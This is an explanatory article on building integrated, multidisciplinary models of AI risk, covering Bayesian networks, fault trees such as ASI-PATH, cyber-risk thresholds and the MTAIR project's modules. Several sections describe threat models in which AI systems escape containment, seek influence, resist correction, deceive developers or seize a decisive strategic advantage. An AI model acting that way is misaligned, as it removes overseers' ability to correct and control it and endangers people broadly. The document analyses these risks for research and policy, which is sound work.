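# Building and judging integrated models of AI risk that draw on several disciplines

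## What integrated models of AI risk are

An integrated model of AI risk combines parts from different disciplines, such as a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, a model of the economy and an account of how companies and states behave. The output of one part becomes the input of another. Researchers build these models because some questions about AI span several fields, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if AI systems did most of the research that improves AI.

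Machine learning can answer part of the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and this workforce builds still better systems. Machine-learning researchers can test how well today's systems do individual jobs in that loop, but they cannot yet infer the strength of the whole loop from the results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the evaluations do not identify how a gain in research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

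Economists have studied that missing quantity for other kinds of research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) disputes this, arguing that even full automation of AI research may not produce an explosion if new ideas get harder to find or if one slow step in the self-improvement loop holds back the rest.

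Neither field covers the word "catastrophe". A fast loop inside a company whose government can see what is going on is one danger; the same loop in a secretive company with a rival three months behind is another, and telling them apart is a job for people who study strategy and institutions. Visibility into the automation of research at frontier companies is in fact the first priority for policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

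The fields also use the same words differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that some definitions of recursive self-improvement would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deliberately includes cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. A probability of catastrophe "given recursive self-improvement" means little unless its author says which definition it assumes.

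### A small example with three modules

Suppose three specialists divide the question between them, using numbers chosen only for illustration. A forecaster puts a 40% chance on AI systems being able to do most AI research before 2030 ("early") and 60% on a later date or never ("late"). An economist puts the chance that companies would then hand the work over quickly at 70% in the early case and 30% in the late one. A specialist in safety and strategy puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 10% if the handover is fast and 2% otherwise.

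Each contribution is a *module*, a part of a model with its own inputs, internal workings and outputs, which someone can build or replace separately. An *interface* is the point where one module's output becomes another module's input. There are two here: the date passes to the economist, and the speed of the handover passes to the safety specialist. The economist's 70% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. Conditional probabilities are what allow the modules to combine:

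- chance of a fast handover: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46
- chance of failure: 0.46 × 0.10 + 0.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.057, or just under 6%

The model can be drawn as three labels with one arrow from date to speed and another from speed to failure. Because no path of arrows leads back to its start, the drawing is a *directed acyclic graph*. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. The graph becomes a *Bayesian network* when each variable is given probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Since there is no arrow from date to failure, the date can affect the danger only through the speed of the handover. Anyone who thinks that safety research simply needs more years would add that arrow. Modellers can represent AI improving AI without a loop by giving each period its own variable, so that the AI of 2028 affects the research of 2029 and no arrow points backwards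 in time.

Real modules rarely have only two possible outcomes. The date could be any year, and the handover could take any number of months. *Monte Carlo simulation* handles this by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, which produces a distribution of outputs. In one run the computer might draw 2029, then a handover of eight months from the distribution for 2029, then failure or no failure with the probability for an eight-month handover. For the simple version above, 10,000 runs would produce about 570 failures, give or take 50.

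The 10% is the weakest number in the example. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, so it has to come from *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists. If their answers ran from 3% to 30%, the result would run from about 2.5% to 15%. Settling the date would matter much less, since the result is 4.4% if "late" is certain and 7.6% if "early" is certain. A team with money for one more study should therefore not spend it on the date, a conclusion that would have been hard to reach from any one module.

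An *integrated assessment model* joins a scientific or technical model to an economic one. The forecaster's and economist's modules would together form one if each were a proper model of its subject. The term comes from climate policy and is still used there. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds the growth of AI to DICE, a well-known model in which the economy drives warming and warming affects the economy.

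This arithmetic can't show whether the specialists meant the same thing. The forecaster's date may be the year in which some system first does the work in a laboratory, at any price. The economist may have read it as the year in which the work costs less than a researcher's salary. Those years could be far apart, and the result would still be just under 6%. This is an *interface mismatch*, in which two joined modules rest on different assumptions about the quantity that passes between them, or about the world in which it holds.

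### Three products under one name

People use "integrated model" for at least three things, which answer different questions.

A map of a debate shows which disputed claims bear on which others. People use it to find the *cruxes*, the claims whose resolution would change someone's conclusion. The largest example is the model of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR). It ends in scenarios of failure and loss of control, and its software can take probabilities. *Map of AI Futures* is a much smaller map, an interactive flowchart in which readers set the conditional probabilities with sliders. Its author calls the resulting numbers highly speculative and offers the map as an aid to conversation.

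Growth simulations track investment, computing power, automation and output over time. The main example is *GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its outputs do not include catastrophe, so even its fastest growth scenarios cannot show whether the resulting world is safe. Other economic models have a variable for harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes human extinction in some scenarios, and finds that reducing the risk is worth paying for even when its probability is low, unless the benefits of advanced AI can grow without bound. But the model calculates how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for growth, and does not estimate how much risk there is.

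A quantified chain from hazard to harm comes closest to what engineers mean by a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. On this view, a high score on a test of hacking ability is an input to the model. The output has to be a likelihood and amount of harm, so the modeller also needs to know who would attack, what they would attack and what the damage would be. Touzet and colleagues found that public examples of such models tend to stay within one domain, such as cyber attacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain.

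The chain must therefore include a harm variable, which MTAIR's map has but GATE does not. Answering the opening question about automated research requires something from both.

### From reactor safety to AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the engineering method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Integrated models of AI risk also draw on climate policy's practice of joining a physical model to an economic one.

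The Uncertain Future was an early attempt to do this for AI. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) developed the web tool in 2008 and presented it in 2009. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that the best-known futurists each told one detailed story, while serious forecasts covered single topics such as the cost of computing. They wanted a single model that combined the factors. *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists the tool's four questions for users: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe would change that timetable, and what would happen if methods of boosting human brains sped up research.

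Users answered with probability distributions, for instance over how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue or how much computation a model of the brain would need. Relevant experts' views appeared beside each entry box, so that someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could use an expert's figure and rely on their own judgment for topics they understood. Users could change any number, but the structure of the network was fixed, so they could not add new arrows.

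The tool's main defect was that it treated a user's uncertainties as independent. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges this and gives the example of brain emulation, which would need both more hardware and better brain scanning if it had to copy individual neurons than if a coarse copy were enough. The general pace of technology is a similar *common cause*, a factor that affects several parameters at once. Ignoring common causes made the tool's probabilities too low for both very early AI and very long stagnation. The model also stopped running when human-level AI arrived, so it had a variable for catastrophes that interrupt AI research but none for catastrophes that AI causes.

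In their 2019 post *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed how disputed hypotheses relate, without assigning numbers. The hypotheses include whether the first general AI will behave like a single goal-directed agent, and whether capabilities will jump suddenly and leave little time to correct mistakes. The arrows between them represent "flows of evidence or soft relations", and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly.

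One commenter noticed that almost everything in the diagram was technical. It left out deliberate misuse and the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default. The second omission affects the technical boxes too, because one approach in the diagram was to use feedback and correct course along the way. The technical hypotheses bear on whether this could work, but whether anyone would do it depends on institutions. The reply conceded that this was a real crux and mentioned that other people were already working on larger models.

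MTAIR was an integrated model that David Manheim introduced in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) as an attempt to turn a map of cruxes into software that could hold probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarised the work.

GATE followed in March 2025. That year the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gave developers a practical reason to quantify risk. It asks signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define them. In December the paper by Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, appeared alongside *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). There was still no consensus on the state of the art by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop with 22 experts.

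### The cases for and against integration

One reason to integrate models of AI risk is that specialists already make assumptions about each other's fields, mostly without writing them down. Somebody who puts the chance of failure at 10% has some speed of deployment in mind. A joined model makes that assumption explicit, so an economist can object to it. Jackson and colleagues count five research traditions that feed into AI risk modelling and judge that none is sufficient alone. Touzet and colleagues argue that estimates without scenarios give an incomplete picture of the risk, and that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. SaferAI staff contributed to both papers, so these opinions are not quite independent. There is also a psychological argument for integration. Rayhawk and colleagues cite research showing that even experts put too much confidence in specific scenarios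 that are easy to picture, and they report that for many users of their tool, the favourite storyline received only a minority of the total probability. Dividing a model into parts also helps two people who disagree find out which part they disagree about.

The case against integrated models is that joining modules adds no knowledge to any of them and can make guesses look like results. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail, but Jackson and colleagues accept that this is not possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. A model that omits a relevant path to disaster will give a lower estimate of the risk. On the economic side, Epoch AI writes in *GATE* that there is very little evidence for setting many key parameters, including the returns to research and how far AI can substitute for human labour. Each extra module also adds an interface where definitions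 can become inconsistent, and the error may not show in the output. The charts of The Uncertain Future would have looked just as orderly to a user who had never thought about correlation. A piecewise estimate is also not always better than an overall hunch. The tool's makers told users that if the two differed wildly, at least one was wrong, and that where the hunch drew on information missing from the pieces, it was "not so obvious which estimate is better".

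## Choosing the question, the modules and the form of the model

Builders create many interface problems when they decide what a model is for and how to divide it, before anyone has supplied a number. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that these structural choices are hard to revisit. Because each choice narrows the next, it helps to start from the decision the model is meant to inform.

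### From the decision to the level of detail

A regulator deciding whether a company may release a new AI system needs a model that is accurate near the line between tolerable and intolerable risk. Where the model errs, it should overestimate the risk. A funder choosing between safety programmes can use a model that is wrong by a factor of ten, as long as it ranks the programmes correctly. Jackson and colleagues think that using one model for such different questions risks systematic distortion. In environmental modelling, *Selecting among five common modelling approaches for integrated environmental assessment and management* (Kelly, Jakeman and colleagues, 2013) lists the model's purpose among the main considerations in choosing an approach, along with the available data and the treatment of uncertainty.

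The decision determines the output variable. In the three-module example this was "catastrophic failure", which is too loose for a real model because it has no date and no minimum size. Company policies have a similar weakness. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed the levels of hacking ability at which AI developers say the danger becomes serious. Many of the definitions rest on words such as "meaningful" and "material". One exception is the policy of Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software. It specifies a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, which a modeller could at least try to calculate.

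The next choice is the model's boundary, which determines what the estimate leaves out. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods produce lower bounds because of such omissions. A lower bound can still help compare interventions, but a regulator who mistakes it for the total risk will approve too much.

The builder can then divide the model into modules. In a good division, few quantities pass between modules, because specialists on both sides must agree on a definition of each quantity, and the specialist receiving them must give an answer for every combination of their values. The economist in the example had two questions to answer, one for an early date and one for a late date. If the forecaster also passed on whether the system was cheap to run and whether several companies had it, the economist would have eight questions to answer.

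A cut can also let too little information through. The date alone is enough only if, once the economist has it, nothing else in the forecaster's module would help estimate the speed of the handover. If the price matters too, the economist will have to assume a price.

Dividing a model by discipline gives each module an obvious owner, but the modules may then have to exchange more quantities than they would if the model were divided elsewhere. For example, a forecast of computing power depends on how much companies will invest, which in turn depends on what the computing power will achieve, and each changes the other every year. These two subjects probably belong in one module, even if two professions have to share it. A model of the damage from a power cut can stay separate, because its main inputs are the length and extent of the outage, whether hackers or a storm caused it.

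The last choice is the level of detail. Workshop participants doubted that sparse and biased data could justify very detailed models, whose results may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A reasonable rule is to split a variable only when there is evidence about its parts, or when the decision affects one part and not the other.

### Six forms and their costs

The form is the mathematical shape that the modules have to fit. Six are common enough to compare.

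| Form | What it represents well | What experts must supply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The combinations of failures that could cause one bad outcome, traced backwards through AND and OR gates | The gates and a probability for each basic failure | Partial failures, changing conditions, causes shared between branches |
| Event tree | The outcomes that could follow one starting event, depending on which safeguards hold | The frequency of the starting event and the chance that each safeguard fails, given what has already happened | Up to twice as many branches with each yes/no step |
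| Bayesian network | Uncertain causes that affect one another | The arrows and a table of probabilities for each variable | Large tables, feedback loops |
| Influence diagram | The same, plus the choices open to a decision-maker | As for a Bayesian network, plus the options and the value of each outcome | The same, and opponents who make choices of their own |
| System of equations solved over time | Quantities that feed back on one another, such as investment and computing power | The equations, starting values and strength of each effect | One-off events, strategic behaviour |
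| Agent-based simulation | Many actors who react to one another, such as attackers and defenders | Rules of behaviour for each type of actor | Results that are hard to explain, and that several different sets of rules could produce |

Builders often combine the forms. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual pairing in engineering, where an event tree traces the sequence after an accident begins and a fault tree gives the chance that each safeguard fails. The forms also overlap mathematically. A fault tree is a Bayesian network in which the probability tables for the gates contain only zeros and ones. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision boxes added. MTAIR chose software for drawing such diagrams.

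Moving from a fault tree to a general Bayesian network makes the model more flexible but requires many more numbers. A yes/no variable with *k* yes/no parents needs 2^*k* probabilities, which is 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. An OR gate replaces all 1,024 with the rule that any one failure is enough. A "noisy-OR" is a compromise in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect. It needs only ten numbers for ten causes, or eleven if the builder allows for causes not on the list. But it assumes that the causes work separately, so it would not suit an attack that requires both skill and money.

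Adding parameters also makes uncertainty harder to model, because any two of them might be correlated. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Most modelers currently avoid this work by assuming independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

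A Bayesian network allows reasoning from effects back to causes. In the three-module example, the chance of a fast handover was 46%. If someone learned only that a catastrophic failure had occurred, that chance would rise to 0.046 / 0.0568, or about 81%. Analysts can use the same calculation to assume a bad outcome and see which causes deserve attention.

The January paper also prefers Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, on the ground that simulation typically needs established historical data. This is not convincing. Touzet and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo simulation when data are scarce, with experts supplying the distributions, and a Bayesian network without historical data also relies on expert judgment. Moreover, Monte Carlo simulation is a method of calculation that works with most of the forms in the table.

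### ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH for one route to catastrophe. People build a "seed" AI, which improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. It then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum did not define how bad a catastrophe must be, but they assumed that humanity's loss of control is not one in itself. A modeller who counts loss of control as a catastrophe needs a different output variable and no longer needs half the tree.

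Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- someone creates a seed AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Lower layers break some of these down further. Human attempts to make the goals safe might use mathematical proof before launch, training while the AI improves itself, or some other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during the AI's rapid improvement, the "takeoff". Barrett and Baum drew the repeated pieces once and reused them as modules. This keeps the drawing small but still leaves 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events to quantify.

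They were also unsure how some parts of the model fit together, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?". One of these joins four kinds of safety measure that a developer could build in before launch, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable. Suppose each measure has a 40% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough for safety, the overall chance of failure is 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. If all four are necessary, it is 1 − 0.6^4, or about 87%. Finding out which gate is right would therefore matter far more than refining the 40%.

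Even the people who draw gates can easily get them wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they write that both must fail. If each failure independently had a 50% chance, the chance that containment fails would be 75% on the first reading and 25% on the second.

Containment and safe goals can't be fully separated either, because both depend on the speed of takeoff. A fast takeoff leaves humans no time to intervene, which makes containment harder and rules out training the AI's goals along the way. A builder who multiplies the two failure probabilities as if they were independent will therefore underestimate the chance that both fail.

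Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used ASI-PATH to quantify a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. One disputed point was whether an AI might on its own develop values that humans would consider desirable. This closely matches one of the six conditions, so the tree shows where the disagreement enters the calculation.

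Baum and colleagues found that differences in expert judgment can have a large effect on the estimated risk. In an invented example, two people agree that the other four conditions have a 10% chance of holding together, but one puts 90% on each of the two conditions about making the goals safe, while the other puts 30%. Their risk estimates are then 8.1% and 0.9%. The dispute also affected what to do, since the best strength of confinement for an AI depended on the balance between two of the disputed parameters.

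### A Bayesian network for cyber thresholds

The January paper by Jackson and colleagues begins with a threshold written in words. Roughly, a company or regulator should treat the risk as intolerable when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defences cannot keep up, or when it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats. The model builder breaks this sentence into variables, gives each a small number of states, and draws arrows between the variables. Test results, incident data and expert judgment supply the probabilities. The output is a variable for the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Given new evidence about any variable, the computer updates the probabilities of all the variables connected to it.

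The paper's example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain information or access. One variable, the increase in phishing due to AI, has four states and might depend on the availability of AI tools and the quality of phishing detection. If each of those also had four states, there would be 16 combinations. Each combination would need three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 100%), making 48 in total. If the increase in phishing also depended on a third four-state variable, the total would rise to 192.

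Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts a success rate at 30% and the builder gives this the weight of 10 observations. If 40 real cases then include 20 successes, the updated estimate is (3 + 20) / 50, or 46%. With a weight of 100, it would be about 36%. They propose basing the weight on the expert's own confidence, which would give overconfident experts too much influence.

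Choosing the arrows also takes care. In a 2024 experiment that the paper cites, AI matched human experts at writing targeted phishing messages, but one AI model also detected 97% of phishing messages without a false alarm. The variable for AI capability therefore needs arrows to both attack and defence. If separate teams built those two modules, one team might assume this year's AI systems and the other last year's.

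The network is so far only an illustration. Its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, while the threshold concerns attackers outpacing society's defences. To connect the two, a builder would need to add at least the number of attacks, the damage and the speed of recovery. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and that society must decide what counts as "intolerable". Their evidence that this form of model can work with sparse data comes from other fields, such as shipping accidents and chemical plants.

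### When the arrows form a loop

Attackers change tactics when defences improve, and defenders then respond. A Bayesian network cannot have arrows in both directions between attack and defence, because it must be acyclic. The same difficulty affects the question about automated AI research, because capability attracts investment, which raises capability. Dropping one of the arrows makes the network valid but removes the feedback that might cause an explosion in capability.

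One remedy is to include a separate copy of each variable for each year, but this can require experts to supply many more probabilities. Suppose capability and investment are each either high or low, and the model covers ten years. Investment depends on capability in the same year, which takes two probabilities, and capability depends on both variables in the previous year, which takes four. Capability in the first year needs one more. If the relationships can change from year to year, the experts must supply 1 + 10 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 57 probabilities. If the relationships stay the same, seven are enough, but that assumption is doubtful if new ideas become harder to find.

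In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues accept that such copies are technically feasible but warn that they add many parameters and much uncertainty. Builders could instead keep a model static and replace it often, or use an agent-based simulation. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

Another remedy is simultaneous solution, which means finding values that satisfy both modules at once. Measure capability *C* and investment *I* in arbitrary units, and suppose that:

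- *C* = 10 + 0.5*I*
- *I* = 4 + 0.8*C*

Both equations hold when *C* and *I* are 20. Running the modules only once in sequence would stop short of this answer. Starting from a capability of 10, the economist would calculate an investment of 12, and the forecaster would then calculate a capability of 16.

Solving the modules simultaneously also has drawbacks. The builder has to run them together, often many times, so specialists can no longer finish their parts separately. The solution gives a resting point but not the path to it or the time needed to reach it, and more complicated equations may have several resting points. The resting point can also be very sensitive to the coefficients. If the 0.5 in the first equation becomes 1, capability at the resting point rises from 20 to 70. If it reaches 1.25, each unit of capability attracts enough investment to produce another whole unit, and no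 solution exists. In this explosive case, the builder would need to solve the equations over time to see how quickly capability grows.

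## Mapping the debate as connected modules in the MTAIR project

ASI-PATH covers one route to catastrophe. The MTAIR team set out to build a single model of most of the debate about advanced AI, including when it will arrive, how suddenly it will improve and whether safety research can keep it under control.

### The team and its plan

The project began as "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Its leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of APL. The team of 16 included Ben Cottier, who had drawn the 2019 map of hypotheses with Rohin Shah. Members from outside APL were volunteers at first and later had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. The Future of Humanity Institute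 paid for Eth's time, and the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy funded Englander's later work.

The model draws on evolutionary biology, neuroscience, economics and the study of computer hardware. Small groups within the team built the modules, mainly from published literature and their own understanding, with feedback from outside researchers. This approach is a weaker kind of integration than joining models that economists or neuroscientists have already built and tested. But it should make it easier to keep definitions consistent, because the same few people often worked on both of the modules being connected.

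The team planned to first draw a qualitative map of how disputed hypotheses bear on one another, on proposed safety programmes and on catastrophe scenarios, and then turn the map into a quantitative model. Experts would supply probabilities, which users could replace with their own, and Monte Carlo simulation would estimate quantities such as the chance that a given safety approach prevents a catastrophe. Manheim also wanted readers' comments on the posts to serve as a form of expert elicitation.

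Most of the map concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth (2021) define HLMI as machines that can, individually or collectively, perform "almost all economically-relevant information-processing tasks that are performed by humans", or can learn to do so quickly by human standards. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because many people read assumptions about the nature of intelligence into those terms.

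### The modules and what they pass on

| Module | Subject | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | Evidence about intelligence from evolution, the brain, human culture and the history of AI | How hard it is to improve intelligence at and beyond HLMI, whether there is a limit nearby, and whether greater intelligence speeds up further gains |
| Hardware progression | Project budgets and the price of computing | The computing power available to an HLMI project in each year |
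| Neuroscience and neurotechnology | Brain scanning and knowledge of how brains work | Inputs to the routes that imitate the brain |
| Race to HLMI | Competition between companies or governments | Larger budgets, faster work on algorithms, more secrecy |
| Paths to HLMI | The ways in which someone could build it | The date and kind of the first HLMI |
| Takeoff and discontinuity | Growth in AI capabilities and the economy around and after HLMI | Whether there is a sudden jump or an intelligence explosion, the new growth rate, and whether many projects have HLMI or only a few |
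| Learned optimisation | Whether training produces a system that pursues goals of its own | The chance that HLMI resists correction or deceives its developers |
| Safety agendas | The success of particular research programmes | The chance that HLMI accepts correction, or has safe goals from the start |
| Failure modes | Misalignment, concentration of power and loss of human control | The model's final outputs |

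The module on analogies contains one of the few calculations the team had implemented by 2021. People often draw conclusions about AI from facts about the brain or evolution, but a well-established fact may be barely relevant. The team therefore used a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each fact by how much more likely it would be if intelligence were easy to improve than if it were hard.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a 60% chance of being uniform in design if improvements are easy and a 40% chance if they are hard. If the odds start even, learning that the cortex is uniform would raise the chance of easy improvements to 60%. A second finding of equal strength would raise it to 69%. The classifier is "naive" because it treats the findings as independent once we know whether improvements are easy or hard. Two facts about the same brain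 probably overlap, so the second should count for less.

The paths module combines three ways of forecasting the date of HLMI. The most detailed one covers seven routes, including improved versions of current deep learning, computer emulation of a whole brain, simulated evolution and a catch-all for methods that nobody has proposed yet. A route succeeds when its hardware and software are both ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds.

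The amount of hardware is the project's budget divided by the price of computing. A race raises the budget, and a large government project raises it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, roughly the share spent on the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

This structure can distort the date even if every estimate is unbiased. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to give a date that is too early, and taking the date of the last of several required ingredients tends to give one that is too late. The team noticed both effects but did not know which was larger, and did not correct for either.

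### Inside the takeoff modules

Martin and Eth distinguish a discontinuity from an intelligence explosion. A discontinuity is a very large and sudden jump in capabilities, well above the previous trend, around the time of HLMI. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which HLMI speeds up progress in its own hardware or software until the rate of progress is almost vertical. The explosion could come years after HLMI, following a period of slower growth.

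They work out the chance of a jump up to HLMI as follows:

1. Either hardware or software is the last missing ingredient, depending on the results of the paths module.
2. If it is hardware, a jump occurs when a system with slightly too little computing power is much less capable than HLMI. The 2021 version assumes a fixed likelihood of this for each kind of HLMI.
3. If it is software, a jump occurs when the last step is a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. Brain emulation is the likely example, because 99% of an emulated brain would presumably have nothing like 99% of its abilities.
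4. If there is no missing gear, the answer depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth assume that breakthroughs are of similar size, so the last one is a big step only if few are left.

The MTAIR team had not settled on a definition of "breakthrough", but they planned to count up to two new paradigms and nine smaller advances as "few", and more than ten paradigms and 100 smaller advances as a "huge number". The estimated number of breakthroughs depends on the kind of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when it arrives, how difficult it is to improve intelligence, and the "hard paths hypothesis", the claim that few environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence.

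Capabilities can also jump after HLMI. The first system might overshoot the human level by a wide margin, or there might be a hardware overhang, meaning so much spare computing power that the system's developers could immediately run many fast copies. In this model, an overhang alone is not enough to cause a jump, because developers could use up the spare capacity gradually as their systems approached HLMI.

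An intelligence explosion through software requires that improvements do not become much harder, that intelligence has no limit just above the human level, and that progress depends more on intelligence than on slow physical processes. An explosion through hardware has similar conditions, but in this case HLMI designs better chips, which increase the number of HLMI researchers. In the model, these are separate paths, and either is enough for an explosion.

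Martin and Eth acknowledge that treating the two paths separately omits a case in which neither would produce an explosion alone but the two together would. Suppose each round of improvement leads to 0.7 of a further round through software and 0.5 through hardware. Each loop would die out by itself, but if the effects simply added up, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. A model with two separate paths would show no explosion in this case.

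The result then determines economic growth. After an explosion, the economy doubles in ever shorter times until it nears physical limits. Otherwise it moves to a new constant growth rate, which Martin and Eth estimate mainly from the speed-ups after the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. That comparison alone suggests a doubling time of a few days or weeks, which the model then adjusts for the difficulty of improving intelligence. They concede that regulation and slow political processes could make growth much slower and that this part needs more detail. The model translates AI progress into growth only roughly and does not represent investment, wages or adoption.

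The modules are more convincing as a way to locate disagreements. Martin and Eth enter into them their understanding of the views of three people who have long argued about takeoff. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, while the economist Robin Hanson does not. Yudkowsky also expects a discontinuity and HLMI in the hands of very few projects, and Christiano expects neither. These differences are connected because the first project to make a sudden jump will probably have no close competitors for a while. Evidence about discontinuities would therefore do more to settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano than evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

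### From agency to catastrophe

The team introduced the model with an example chain of reasoning. People dispute whether HLMI will be "agentive", meaning that it pursues goals as an agent does. The answer affects whether HLMI would try to modify itself or design successors. People also dispute whether it could succeed, and the answer to that helps determine whether takeoff could be very fast. A fast takeoff changes the chance of catastrophe.

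The published modules do not quite follow this chain. Martin and Eth mention no variable for agency in their account of takeoff. An explosion through software depends on HLMI existing and on the conditions about difficulty, limits and bottlenecks. This may be the better model, since a company could use a system with no goals of its own to do AI research. If so, the dispute about agency matters less to the speed of takeoff than the example suggests.

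*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) brings agency into the model later, through influence-seeking behaviour. An AI system seeks influence if it tends to increase its ability to manipulate people as a means to other ends. Agency makes this more likely because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different goals would all find resources, survival and influence useful. The module for agency was "still a work in progress", and the team did not describe its contents in the series, so the first link in the example was the least developed.

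From there, one path to catastrophe passes through a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to neutralise all opposition. Three things must be true of the leading project:

- It is able to gain such an advantage. Faster economic growth after HLMI makes this more likely by widening the project's lead over its rivals.
- It chooses to do so, either because its HLMI seeks influence or because the people in charge direct it to.
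- It is misaligned, meaning that either the HLMI's goals or those people's goals would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The HLMI's own goals can be the problem only if developers failed to align it in advance and also failed to correct its behaviour afterwards. Correction is less likely to work if takeoff is fast, or if the system seeks influence and so may hide what it is doing.

The speed of takeoff therefore affects both the leading project's power and the alignment of its HLMI. Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally likely. Suppose also that after a fast takeoff, the project has an 80% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 60% chance that its HLMI is misaligned, while after a slow one, each chance is 20%. If the two outcomes are independent once takeoff speed is known, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 26%. Multiplying the overall chances, 50% and 40%, would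 give 20%. MTAIR's map shows this dependence with arrows, but ASI-PATH's tree did not show it.

The other group of outcomes involves loss of control without a single winner. In a "slow-rolling catastrophe", many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly off course. In a "correlated automation failure", many misaligned systems collectively take power. In "extreme Moloch", the AI systems do as people ask, but competition between those people destroys most of what they value. Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledge that these categories are too clear-cut. The model also excludes recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where only some HLMI systems are aligned.

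All these outputs are points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely. The team did not model the catastrophe itself in detail because it could happen in so many ways. Even with every probability filled in, the model would give the likelihood of these outcomes but not the amount of harm, and Touzet and colleagues require both.

### How to read the arrows

An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change the probability of B. It does not necessarily mean that A causes B, and the team described the model as "not a causal model per se".

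An arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs remaining because the date is good evidence about the number. If HLMI is coming soon, few breakthroughs can be left. The causal influence runs the other way, since the number of breakthroughs needed affects how long the work takes. Martin and Eth reassure readers that it is fine if the logic feels "backwards".

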